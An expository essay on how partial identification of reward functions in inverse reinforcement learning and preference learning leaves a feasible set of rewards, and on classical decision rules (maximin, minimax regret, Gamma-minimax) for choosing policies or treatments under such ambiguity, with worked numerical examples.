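# Decision rules for reward learning when the reward is only partially identified

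## What feedback about a reward leaves undecided

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers what someone wants from their actions, or from which of two things they say they prefer. It tries to recover a reward function, a rule that scores every action in every situation. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, illustrate how different reward functions can fit the same behavior with the example of a driver who is late and does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. The driver may like speed, so that fast driving scores well on any day, or dislike being late, so that fast driving scores well only when time is short. Both reward functions fit the observation perfectly, but on an unhurried day a driver who likes speed would still do 100, while one who only dislikes being late would do 50.

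Filming the same driver on a thousand more late mornings would not show which reward function is correct, because both predict the same behavior on every one of them. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind narrow the unknown quantity only to a set of possibilities. A system that has to act or make a forecast without knowing which reward in the set is correct needs a rule for choosing. People have proposed several, from guarding against the worst case to averaging over a prior, and all of them start from this set.

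### Policies, occupancy and return

The usual model of step-by-step action is the Markov decision process. It has states (the driver is late or not late), actions (drive fast, drive slowly), a starting state that may be random, a fixed number of steps, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. A reward function r completes the model by assigning a number, here between 0 and 1, to each action in each state at each step. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step.

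The return of a policy is its expected total reward. To compute it one needs to know how often the policy leads to each action in each state, and that is the policy's occupancy: d(h, s, a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so each combination contributes its probability times its reward:

J(π; r) = Σ d(h, s, a) · r(h, s, a)

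The sum runs over all steps, states and actions, so return is the inner product of occupancy and reward. The policy and the environment affect return only through d, and the preferences affect it only through r. Return is therefore linear in the reward. Two policies with the same occupancy have the same return under every reward function, so no preference could separate them in that environment.

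The regret of a policy under a reward r is the return of the best policy under r minus the return of that policy under r.

Suppose the driver makes a single decision on each trip, whether to drive fast or slowly. The speed reward gives 1 for driving fast and 0 for driving slowly, whether or not the driver is late. The lateness reward gives the same scores on late trips and the reverse on unhurried ones. If every trip starts late, a policy of always driving fast puts all its occupancy on the pair (late, fast) and has a return of 1 under both rewards. So does a policy of driving fast only when late, because no trip is unhurried. If half the trips start unhurried, always driving fast still has a return of 1 under the speed reward, but its return under the lateness reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, while the best policy's is 1. Always driving fast therefore has a regret of 0 if the driver likes speed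 and ½ if the driver only dislikes being late.

### From feedback to a set of rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, the recorded behaviour of an expert. In preference-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the feedback consists of comparisons in which a person picks the better of two trajectories (complete records of states and actions). The return of a trajectory, written G below, is the sum of the rewards along it.

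Copying an expert's policy is simpler than inferring a reward, but a copied policy gives no guidance in states the expert never reached, whereas a reward in principle still applies there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the case for inferring a reward to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy, and that a learner can use it to build a competent agent.

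Behaviour constrains a reward only under an assumption about how the reward produced the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli therefore treat each piece of feedback as a pair, made up of data and an assumption. The feasible set, which econometricians call the identified set, contains all reward functions consistent with the pair. Several pieces of feedback together leave the intersection of their feasible sets. The revised version of their paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), lists the common cases, five of which appear here. E is the expert's policy, A and B are two trajectories, and each maximum is over all policies.

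| Feedback | Assumed link to the reward | Feasible set: every r for which |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | No policy has a higher return than the expert's | J(E; r) = max J(π; r) |
| Expert within t of optimal | The expert falls short of the best return by at most t | J(E; r) ≥ max J(π; r) − t |
| Entropy-regularised expert | The expert maximises return plus β times the randomness of the choices | E maximises J(π; r) + β · entropy(π) |
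| Hard preference for B over A | The person never misjudges the returns | G(A; r) ≤ G(B; r) |
| Known probability q of picking B over A | Bradley-Terry model | exp G(B; r) / (exp G(A; r) + exp G(B; r)) = q |

Suppose all the footage shows late trips and the driver speeds on every one. If the driver is an optimal expert, the feasible set contains every r that scores fast driving at least as high as slow driving when late. This inequality constrains two of the toy reward's four entries, and the other two, for unhurried trips, can be anything. Even a reward of zero everywhere is in the set, since every policy is optimal for it. If the driver can fall short of optimal by up to t, the set also includes rewards under which driving slowly would have been slightly better even when late.

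An entropy-regularised expert facing a single decision picks each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). If the driver speeds on 60% of late trips and β is 1, then the reward for driving fast on those trips must exceed the reward for driving slowly by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The driver's choices now give an equation instead of an inequality, but they constrain the rewards for unhurried trips no more than before.

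The Bradley-Terry model brings the same kind of noise to comparisons. It supposes that a person picks B over A with the probability in the last row of the table, which depends only on the gap between the two returns. At a gap of zero the choice is a coin toss. At a gap of 1.1 the person picks the better trajectory about three times in four, and at 2.2 about nine times in ten. Solving for the gap gives

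G(B; r) − G(A; r) = ln(q / (1 − q)),

so a known choice probability amounts to one linear equation in the entries of r. A hard preference gives only an inequality.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a noisy judge can reveal more about a reward than a perfect one. If every reward doubles, a perfect judge's rankings stay the same, but a Bradley-Terry judge who used to pick trajectory B over trajectory A three times in four now picks it nine times in ten. How often the judge makes mistakes therefore carries information about how much better one trajectory is than another. This can matter a good deal in an environment with chance in it, where choosing a policy often means choosing between gambles. Knowing that someone ranks X above Y above Z does not settle whether they would take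 Y over a coin toss between X and Z.

But this advantage holds only if the same pairs come up often enough to measure q and the noise has exactly the assumed form. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, notes that a rescaled reward with suitably rescaled noise can be observationally equivalent to the original. So an analyst who does not know how noisy the judge is again cannot determine the reward's scale.

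Lazzati and Metelli simulated a person whose reward depends on only three numbers, the values of meeting a ball, a square or a triangle on a road. They generated six pieces of feedback consistent with that reward: one set of demonstrations, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Under the true reward, the return of always steering right exceeds that of always steering left by 0.39. Over the feasible set, this difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback does not determine which policy the person prefers. The researchers supplied the exact policies and transition probabilities, so scarce data did not cause this ambiguity.

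### Three kinds of ignorance

Sampling error, the familiar kind, shrinks with more data. If an observer sees 100 late trips and the driver speeds on 60 of them, the estimated frequency has a standard error of about five percentage points. With 10,000 trips, it falls to about half a point. For problems like the road simulation, Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the loss from their procedure is at most I + ε, where ε is the sampling and computing error and I is the smallest loss that any choice could guarantee over the whole feasible set. The number of trajectories that suffices for a given ε grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as much data, but more of the same data does not reduce I.

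I is the loss due to partial identification. The driver's case is an example of a general problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even complete knowledge of an entropy-regularised expert's choice probabilities determines the reward only up to "shaping", a credit that the agent gains in one state and gives back in the next. Data of a different kind can help. Observing a single unhurried trip would resolve much of the ambiguity about the driver, and the results of Skalse and colleagues suggest that combining data from several environments could reduce ambiguity more generally, but often nobody can collect such data.

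Misspecification is a false assumption about how the feedback depends on the reward, and it can exclude the true reward from the feasible set. Sometimes the feasible set is empty, which reveals the error. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β equal to 1, an entropy-regularised driver would speed on at most 73% of late trips, so no reward fits a driver who always speeds. More often the error goes unnoticed. Suppose that the recordings do not include whether the driver was late. The analyst's model then has one state where it should have two, the 60% yields a gap of 0.41 in favour of fast driving, and ten thousand trips make that figure very precise. But if the driver only dislikes being late, the figure is wrong for every day when the driver is not late. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs or constraints when the model omits a state.

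Some misspecification is almost certain with human data. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's demonstrations are rarely optimal, that their errors rarely fit standard noise models, and that the paper's results assume correctly specified data. *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, an Oxford thesis, says it is practically impossible to fully capture the relationship between human preferences and behaviour with a simple model.

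Every reward that makes the expert optimal also makes the expert optimal to within t, so assuming exact optimality never enlarges the feasible set, and the problem looks easier. Lazzati and Metelli observe that an analyst can shrink I this way, but only by accepting a misspecification error that nobody can measure. They accept this trade-off as long as the stricter assumption seems realistic enough. That is sensible advice, but it relies heavily on a judgment that the feedback itself may never test. Any guarantee over the feasible set, whichever decision rule is used, holds only if the set contains the true reward.

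### Why the intended use matters

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the rewards compatible with the feedback lead to the same outcome in the application at hand, so a large feasible set need not be a problem.

Imitation in the old environment is the clearest case. The loss is the gap between the expert's return and the copy's return. A copy with the expert's occupancy has zero loss under every reward function, so the imitator does not need to know which one is true. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used a version of this in 2004. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, matching the expert's expected discounted feature totals is enough to imitate, though, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* stresses, it does not identify the weights. Planning in the old environment is just as safe if the expert is optimal,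 because the expert's policy is by definition optimal for every reward in the feasible set.

The protection can vanish in a new environment. The driver example shows this for a state missing from the footage, but it can also happen in familiar states. Suppose the reward depends on where an action leads, and in the old environment an action led to place X or place Y with equal chance. Data that reveal only the action's expected reward fit both "1 for X, 0 for Y" and "0 for X, 1 for Y", since both average ½. If the action always leads to X in the new environment, its expected reward is 1 under the first and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If an action's transition probabilities have changed, then for any chosen value, some reward that fits the old data gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The theorem requires that the reward can depend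 on the next state, so this particular ambiguity disappears for rewards that depend only on state and action.

When we forecast someone else's behaviour, their beliefs are unknown as well as their reward. A driver might speed because they are mistaken about the limit, rather than because they like speed or are late. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats both the agent's reward and its model of the world as only partially identified by behaviour.

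The size of the disagreement also matters. Lazzati and Metelli imagine a single decision with two feasible rewards. Under the first, action 1 scores 1 and action 2 scores 0. Under the second, action 1 scores 1 − Δ and action 2 scores 1. The best action differs, so the feedback fails a yes-or-no test of whether it is good enough for planning. Yet action 1 has a regret of at most Δ whichever reward is true, and if Δ is 0.01, few people would object to taking it. On an unhurried day, driving fast has a regret of 0 under one of the driver's two rewards and 1 under the other, which is the largest difference the scale permits.

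According to Lazzati and Metelli, most popular algorithms return one feasible reward, chosen by a heuristic or by how the optimiser breaks ties, and whoever uses the result plans as if that reward were the true one. This does no harm in imitation. But suppose a self-driving car has learned from the late driver and will make half its trips unhurried. Always driving fast has a regret of 0 if the speed reward is true and ½ if the lateness reward is true. Slowing down when there is no hurry has a regret of ½ if the speed reward is true and 0 if the lateness reward is true. If no further feedback is coming, the car's designers have to decide which policy to deploy without knowing which reward is true.

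## Decision rules for choosing without agreed probabilities (1939–1989)

Statisticians worked on the car designers' problem long before anyone tried to learn a reward. From 1939 Abraham Wald, later a professor at Columbia University, developed a theory of decisions in which the chooser knows the loss from each option in each possible state of the world but has no probabilities for the states. For Wald, the unknown state was the process that generates the data. It can also be a reward function, because the theory only needs a table of what each option yields in each state.

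Suppose the feasible set contains just two rewards, r1 and r2, and the designers can deploy one of four policies. Policy A is best if r1 is true and worthless if r2 is true, and policy B is the reverse. Policies C and D are compromises.

| Policy | Return under r1 | Return under r2 | Worst return | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
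| B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

### The worst return and the largest regret

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, calls a solution minimax if it makes the largest risk as small as possible, where risk means expected loss. For returns, which one wants to be large, the same rule becomes maximin:

choose π to maximise min J(π; r),

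where the minimum runs over every r in the feasible set. Maximin picks D, which guarantees 5.5. Wald thought such a solution reasonable when no probabilities for the states exist or the experimenter does not know them. He also wanted minimax solutions for a more technical purpose, as a tool for proving theorems about which decision rules are worth considering at all.

The statistician Leonard Savage measured loss differently. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first came out in 1954, takes the loss of an act to be its regret, R(π; r), measured against the best act available. The rule is then to

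choose π to minimise max R(π; r),

where the maximum again runs over the feasible set. Minimax regret picks C, whose largest regret is 4. (Savage disliked the word "regret", which he found emotional and misleading, since the person may never learn what they missed.)

Savage had assumed that Wald meant regret all along. In Wald's typical problems, the best act in each state has zero loss, as a perfect guess does when someone estimates a quantity, so minimizing the maximum loss is the same as minimizing the maximum regret. Wald corrected the assumption only in conversation, saying that the regret rule was Savage's invention and that he was tentatively sympathetic to it.

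Maximin and minimax regret can recommend different policies when the best return differs between rewards, as it does here (10 against 8). Subtracting 5 from every return under r1 changes no regrets and no comparisons between policies under either reward, so minimax regret still picks C. But the worst returns of C and D become 1 and 0.5, so maximin switches from D to C. This matters for learned rewards because comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot identify a constant added to the reward at every step. An analyst who sets that constant by convention, separately for each candidate reward, can change which policy maximin recommends.

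### Randomising and the minimax theorem

The designers can lower the largest expected regret below 4 by randomising between policies. If they deploy C with probability 8/9 and A with probability 1/9, the expected regret is 8/9 × 4 = 32/9 (about 3.56) under r1 and 8/9 × 3 + 1/9 × 8 = 32/9 under r2. No other mixture does better. Randomising does not help under maximin, where D alone remains the best choice.

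Someone with a definite probability for each reward would have no reason to mix. As Savage notes, the expected return of a mixture is an average of the expected returns of its parts, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Mixing helps against a worst case because C does comparatively well where A does badly.

In 1945 Wald connected his theory to John von Neumann's work on zero-sum games. The experimenter chooses a decision rule, "Nature" chooses the state, and the risk is the experimenter's loss and Nature's gain. Wald conceded that Nature hardly aims to maximize the risk, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since its choice is unknown. A mixed strategy for Nature is a probability distribution over the states, and so is a prior.

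Von Neumann's minimax theorem holds for any such game with finitely many options on each side. In terms of regret,

min over mixtures q of max over r of R(q; r) = max over priors p of min over policies π of E_p[R(π; r)],

where E_p is the expectation when the reward has distribution p. On the left, the designers commit to a mixture and the worst reward follows. On the right, somebody fixes a prior first and the designers respond to it as well as they can. The theorem guarantees that moving first costs neither side anything, provided that both can randomise. Without mixtures the left side of the example is 4 and the right side is still 32/9.

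A prior that achieves the maximum on the right is called least favourable, because no other prior gives its best response a higher expected risk. In the example, it puts 5/9 on r1. Under this prior, A and C both have an expected regret of 32/9 (about 3.56), D has about 3.61 and B about 5.56. Any mixture of A and C is therefore a best response, but only the mixture with weights 1/9 and 8/9 also keeps the regret down to 32/9 whichever reward is true. Wald used this as a test. If a best response to some prior has a largest risk no higher than its expected risk under that prior, then the response is minimax and the prior is least favourable.

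For returns, a least favourable prior minimises the best achievable expected return. Any prior that gives r1 a probability from 5/16 to 1/2 does this, because D is then a best response and yields 5.5. The least favourable prior therefore depends on whether one uses returns or regrets, and it does not represent anyone's opinion about which reward is true.

The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many options. In Wald's example, two players each name a positive whole number, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Whoever reveals their strategy first, even a randomised one, can expect to lose almost every time, so the two sides of the equation are −1 and 1. Feasible sets of rewards are usually infinite too, but Wald extended the theorem to games where one player's strategies form a suitably compact set. Bounded rewards on finitely many states and actions satisfy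 that condition.

### One prior, or several

The older answer is to adopt a prior and maximise the expected return, E_p[J(π; r)]. Savage defended this rule by arguing that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain postulates behaves as if they had such probabilities. If p is the probability of r1, the expected return is 10p for A, 8(1 − p) for B, 5 + p for C and 5.5 for D. When p is 0.6, A has the highest expected return, 6, against 5.6 for C. Under a single prior, maximising expected return and minimising expected regret rank the policies identically. Expected regret is the expected return of the best policy for each reward minus that of the chosen policy, and the first term is the same whatever the designers choose.

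But the designers may be unable to say whether p is 0.6 or 0.55, and at 0.55 the best policy is C. In the early 1950s the statisticians Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good proposed a compromise that later became known as Gamma-minimax. The chooser names a set of priors, Gamma, and then acts to

minimise max E_p[loss(π; r)],

with the maximum over all p in Gamma. The loss can be the negative of the return or the regret. (Conditional value at risk, a later rule, instead keeps one prior and averages over its worst outcomes.)

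If Gamma contains a single prior, the rule is ordinary Bayesian expected value. If Gamma contains every prior, the worst expected loss equals the loss under the worst reward, because one of the priors gives that reward probability 1 and an average cannot exceed its largest value. Gamma-minimax then reduces to maximin or minimax regret, depending on the loss. For a case between these extremes, suppose Gamma contains every prior that gives r1 a probability from 0.55 to 0.75.

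| Policy | Lowest expected return | Highest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| B | 2 | 7.5 |
| C | 5.55 | 3.75 |
| D | 5.5 | 4 |

The rule picks C when applied to returns and A when applied to regret. The choices differ because the expected return of the best policy for each reward, 8 + 2p, now varies with the prior. C has its lowest expected return at p = 0.55, where r1 is least likely, but its highest expected regret at p = 0.75, where the return lost by not choosing A is greatest. If the designers can randomise, applying the rule to regret again gives the earlier mixture of C and A. Its expected regret is 32/9 under every prior, slightly below 3.6, and no mixture could do better because the least favourable prior, 5/9, lies inside Gamma.

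In the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi objected to judging each option by its worst prior. In his theory, a person first keeps the E-admissible options, which are those that maximise expected payoff under at least one prior in the set. With p between 0.55 and 0.75, these are C (for p up to 5/9) and A (for p from 5/9 upwards). D is excluded because it is best only for p between 5/16 and 1/2. The person can then choose between A and C with a second test, such as the worst payoff, which selects C. The order of the two steps matters because a worst-case rule applied directly can select an option that is not best under any prior in the set, as the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld later stressed.

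So far somebody has to supply the set of priors. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 how a set can be read off from a person's choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, characterise preferences that rank every act f by

J(f) = min ∫ u(f) dP, with the minimum over all P in C.

Here u is a utility function and C is a closed, convex set of probability measures. The rule has the same form as Gamma-minimax applied to payoffs, but the result derives C from preferences instead of taking it as given. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function and set C reproduce them, and C is unique except in a degenerate case.

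Gilboa and Schmeidler's two most important axioms are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. The usual independence axiom of expected utility requires that a preference between two acts survive when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act. Certainty-independence requires this only when the third act is constant, with the same payoff in every state. Uncertainty aversion allows a person who is indifferent between two acts to prefer a mixture of them. When C contains every prior, A and B are equally bad, because each has a worst return of 0. A fair coin toss between them yields 5 under r1 and 4 under r2, so its worst return is 4. The usual independence axiom would rule out this preference for hedging.

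Behaviour that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 motivated maxmin expected utility. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black in unknown proportions. Many people are indifferent about which colour to bet on but would rather bet on the urn with the known mix. No single probability of red in the unknown urn explains this, since the chances of red and of black would both have to be below one half. A set of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 does explain it, because the worst-case chance of winning is 0.4 for either colour, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. Maxmin expected utility is therefore a plausible description of how people choose, but an axiom that describes a common preference does not settle whether a designer should choose this way.

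### What a new option can do to the old ones

Suppose the designers discover a fifth policy, E, with a return of 0 under r1 and 12 under r2. This raises the best return under r2 from 8 to 12, which adds 4 to every other policy's regret under r2. The largest regrets become 12 for A, 10 for B, 7 for C, 6.5 for D and 10 for E. Minimax regret now picks D instead of C. Adding E has reversed the order of C and D, even though their returns haven't changed and E isn't chosen.

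Herman Chernoff raised this objection in the early 1950s. Savage says, roughly, that a butcher's customer who settled on chicken and then asked for duck on hearing that there was also goose would seem confused. Minimax regret violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected value under a fixed prior satisfies it, and so does maximin, because a policy's worst return depends only on that policy.

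The problem remains when the designers can randomise, though the example has to change. After E is added, the best mixture deploys C with probability 10/13 and E with probability 3/13, so E is no longer irrelevant. But if E returns 10 under r2 instead of 12, all regrets under r2 rise by 2 from their original values, D's regrets both become 4.5, and no mixture has a lower maximum regret. The designers would then switch from a mixture of A and C to D alone, which they had not been using, even though they still make no use of E. Savage proves that this can happen over whole ranges of payoffs.

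Savage accepted that adding an option can reverse minimax regret's choice between two others, but he denied that this was fatal. He agreed that it would be absurd to claim that the rule finds the best act, and defended it as a rule of thumb for situations in which nobody can say what "best" means. He also offered a second reading, in which the rule chooses for a group whose members share the same tastes but hold different probabilities, such as a jury. The group picks the act that minimises the largest loss any member expects relative to the act that member likes most. The reversal looks less strange in this setting. For example, a banquet committee about to compromise on chicken might well compromise on duck once somebody mentions goose. This reading is more helpful when the feasible rewards stand for people with conflicting views than when one reward is true and the designers do not know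 which.

Chernoff's objection was part of a wider effort to judge the rules by general conditions. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reports that the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed ranking options by a weighted average of their best and worst payoffs, took the axioms for that rule in 1951 from a discussion paper by Chernoff. The best-known treatment is *Games Against Nature* (1951) by the mathematician John Milnor, which studied the main criteria axiomatically. Four of its conditions show how the criteria differ. In the table, "equal weights" means the old advice to treat all states as equally likely.

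| Condition | Equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new option leaves the ranking of the old ones alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding a constant to all returns under one reward changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing the same reward twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| A mixture of two equally good options is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Policy E shows the first failure, and taking 5 off every return under r1 showed the second. The third arises when the analyst gives each listed reward equal weight. With r1 and r2 listed once each, C and D tie at 5.5. If the analyst lists r1 twice, perhaps because two formulas turn out to describe the same reward, its weight rises to 2/3 and A scores highest, at about 6.67.

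The conditions conflict, because the only ranking that treats the states symmetrically, respects dominance and meets the first two conditions is the equal-weights rule, which violates the third. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, similarly lists eight desirable properties and shows that none of the common criteria satisfies all of them. An iterated form of minimax regret does, but only for decision problems that meet further conditions.

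Which condition to give up therefore depends on the application. The third seems hard to drop for learned rewards, since the number of times a reward appears in a list is arbitrary. It is more doubtful for a jury. Savage himself called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence however many members hold it. The second condition also looks attractive wherever the feedback does not determine the zero point of the reward. Keeping both leads towards minimax regret, which means accepting menu dependence.

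The economist Jörg Stoye later argued that this dependence on the menu is acceptable. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) unifies several axiom systems for the rule. The axioms describe what a person would choose from each menu, without assuming a single ranking across all menus. A weaker condition, with a forerunner in Milnor's list, can replace full independence: adding an option that is not strictly best in any state should not affect the choice among the others. Adding a policy with returns of 3 and 7 to the example has no effect, because 10 and 8 remain the best returns. Adding E does have an effect, because E is the best policy under r2 and so changes the designers' regret there.

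Stoye uses failures of independence to identify ambiguity, which means having no single prior. Minimising expected regret under one prior never produces a reversal like the one between C and D, so a reversal indicates that the chooser is taking more than one prior seriously. In another article that year, Stoye (2011) derives Bayesian and minimax criteria within one axiomatic framework, for a person who has several models of the world but no probabilities for them. This answers the charge that minimax regret is incoherent, but the reversal is still just as hard to explain to a client. A practical worry also remains, because somebody has to decide which policies count as available before anyone can compute a regret.

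### The charge of pessimism

In 1951 Savage called the original payoff form of Wald's rule "ultra-pessimistic". He later gave the example of a person about to use a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one means a loss of 1 unit in either case. Using it brings a gain of 1 if the ladder is sound and a loss of 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the person throws it away, which may be sensible. But suppose the person can first test the ladder for free. If the ladder is defective, the best possible payoff is still −1, and a plan guarantees it only by discarding the ladder after every test result that a defective ladder could produce. So unless some result would prove the ladder sound, a person following maximin discards it whatever the result.

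Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem. Discarding the ladder has a regret of 0 if it is defective and 2 if it is sound, while using it has a regret of 9 if it is defective and 0 if it is sound. If the test is right 90% of the time, following it has an expected regret of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. Without the test, the best randomised choice has a largest expected regret of about 1.64, so a person who minimises the largest regret will use the evidence.

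Puppe and Schlag (2006) state the more general complaint that maximin concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, no matter how low they are. If every return under r1 in the running example were 20 lower, the worst case would always be r1, and maximin would pick A, ignoring r2. Milnor's axioms also support maximin less strongly than they seem to. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms single out maximin only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If one state is always worse than all the others, the axioms also permit a rule that ignores the bad state, on the reasoning that no action could turn out well there.

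Minimax regret is pessimistic in its own way. Savage discusses estimating an unknown proportion from n observations with squared-error loss. The minimax estimate shifts the observed frequency slightly towards one half. For n of 100,000, its largest expected loss is about 0.6% lower than that of the plain frequency, but its expected loss is lower only if the true proportion is within about 0.04 of one half. At a proportion of 0.8, the plain frequency has an expected loss more than a third lower, and few statisticians would give that up for so small an improvement in the worst case.

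A decision maker whose rule uses no probabilities cannot make use of what everybody knows. Under minimax regret, for example, they would toss a fair coin to decide whether to take any even-odds bet. Savage's example was a bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970, which he considered obviously bad.

The main defence of a worst-case rule is that its guarantee doesn't require agreement about probabilities. Savage imagines a colleague who insists, from long experience or a tip from a broker, that another act is better. The person who chose the minimax act can reply that their greatest possible loss is a known amount, and that the colleague cannot claim the same for the alternative. Savage found this persuasive when the guaranteed maximum is small compared with what is at stake, and he thought it often would be, because inexpensive observations can reduce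 it. By the 1971 preface, he no longer accepted even this argument and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

The argument based on easily obtained observations is weakest under partial identification, because more data of the same kind cannot improve the guarantee. In the running example, that guarantee is a regret of 32/9 on a scale that reaches 10. The complaint that the rule ignores evidence also loses some of its force, since the evidence has already been used to determine the set. The remaining disagreement is about stakes. Maximin protects the level of the outcome, which is what matters if some outcomes are ruinous, whereas minimax regret treats a drop from 10 to 6 exactly like a drop from 4 to 0.

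### Plans that do not survive new information

A person with one prior can work out in advance what to do after each possible observation. When the observation arrives and they update by Bayes' rule, the planned action is still the best one. With a set of priors, the planned action may no longer be the best one after the observation, even if the person updates each prior correctly.

Let Gamma contain all priors that give r1 a probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and suppose the designers maximise the lowest expected return over Gamma. Before they deploy anything, they will see a signal that indicates the true reward with 80% reliability, whichever reward is true. One plan is to use A if the signal indicates r1 and B if it indicates r2. This plan has an expected return of 8 under r1 and 6.4 under r2, so its lowest expected return over Gamma is 6.56. No other plan without randomisation does as well,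 and using D regardless of the signal yields 5.5.

Suppose the signal indicates r1. Updating every prior gives probabilities of r1 from about 0.31 to 0.97. At the lower end, A has an expected return of 3.1 and C has 5.3, so the designers switch to D. If the signal indicates r2 instead, the probability of r1 ranges from about 0.03 to 0.69. B's expected return falls to 2.5 at the upper end, and the designers again switch to D. They therefore know before seeing the signal that they will abandon the plan, even though by their own standard they would do better to commit to it in advance.

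This is called dynamic inconsistency, and it arises because the worst prior differs between stages. Before the signal, the designers judge the whole plan by a single prior, and any prior that is bad for A is good for B. After the signal, only one branch is left, and they judge it by the prior that is worst for that branch. They can avoid the inconsistency by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it, but then they must be willing to take an action that no longer has the best worst case under their current set of priors.

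Updating prior by prior can also stop someone from learning at all. If Gamma contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1, it still does after any number of imperfect signals, because every posterior in that range comes from some prior in Gamma. Halpern and Leung (2013) address this problem in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. They attach a weight to each probability measure and adjust the weights as evidence comes in, so that a measure that predicted the data badly counts for less in the worst-case calculation. This restores some learning, but only where the measures disagree about the data, so two rewards that predict exactly the same feedback would keep their relative weights however much feedback arrived.

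## Choosing treatments when data give only bounds (1989–2026)

Evaluating a medical treatment raises the same difficulty. A patient either takes a drug or does not, so nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared otherwise, and a larger sample only adds patients with the same gap in their records. Around 1990 the economist Charles Manski and the epidemiologist James Robins showed that, without guessing the missing outcomes, an analyst can infer only a range for the treatment's effect. Manski then asked what a planner who knows only that range should do, and econometricians have been refining the answer since.

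### From missing outcomes to bounds

Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Half the people in a large population took a treatment, and their mean outcome was 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the other half. To find the mean outcome if everyone took the treatment, one would need to know how it would have worked for the half who went without, and their results could average anything from 0 to 1. The mean outcome if nobody took it has the same gap for the other half:

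everyone treated: ½ × 0.7 + ½ × (0 to 1) = 0.35 to 0.85

nobody treated: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0 to 1) = 0.25 to 0.75

The effect of treating everyone is the difference between the two. Its lower bound is L = 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.4 and its upper bound is U = 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6. The observed difference of 0.2 lies inside this interval, but it equals the true effect only if the two halves were comparable, and people who choose a treatment often differ from people who don't.

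With outcomes between 0 and 1 and no further assumptions, the interval for the treatment effect always has length 1 and includes 0, so the data alone never establish whether the treatment helps. Extra assumptions can shorten the interval, though it may still include 0. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, asks which students would earn more by continuing their education beyond high school, using records of 3,010 young men in the United States. About half of them continued, and 68% had grown up near a four-year college. Comparing men who lived near a college with men who did not tightens the bounds if living near one affects earnings only through education and is unrelated to hidden causes of earnings, such as a taste for study.

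### Treating a fraction of the population

Let a be the share of people the planner treats. If the effect is a positive number u, the people left out miss it and the regret is u(1 − a). If u is negative, the regret is −u · a. The largest regret over the interval is therefore the larger of U(1 − a) and −L · a. The first falls as a rises and the second grows, so the best guarantee is where they are equal:

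a = U / (U − L) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6

| Share treated | Regret if the effect is 0.6 | Regret if the effect is −0.4 | Largest regret | Lowest mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Minimax regret treats 60% of people. Maximin treats everyone, because the lowest possible mean outcome rises from 0.25 when nobody is treated to 0.35 when everyone is. Maximin uses only these two lower bounds, and a lower bound is high partly because many people already had that treatment. If only 30% of the population had taken the treatment, with the same observed means, the lower bounds would be 0.21 for treating everyone and 0.35 for treating nobody. Maximin would then treat nobody, while the minimax-regret share would fall only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.56.

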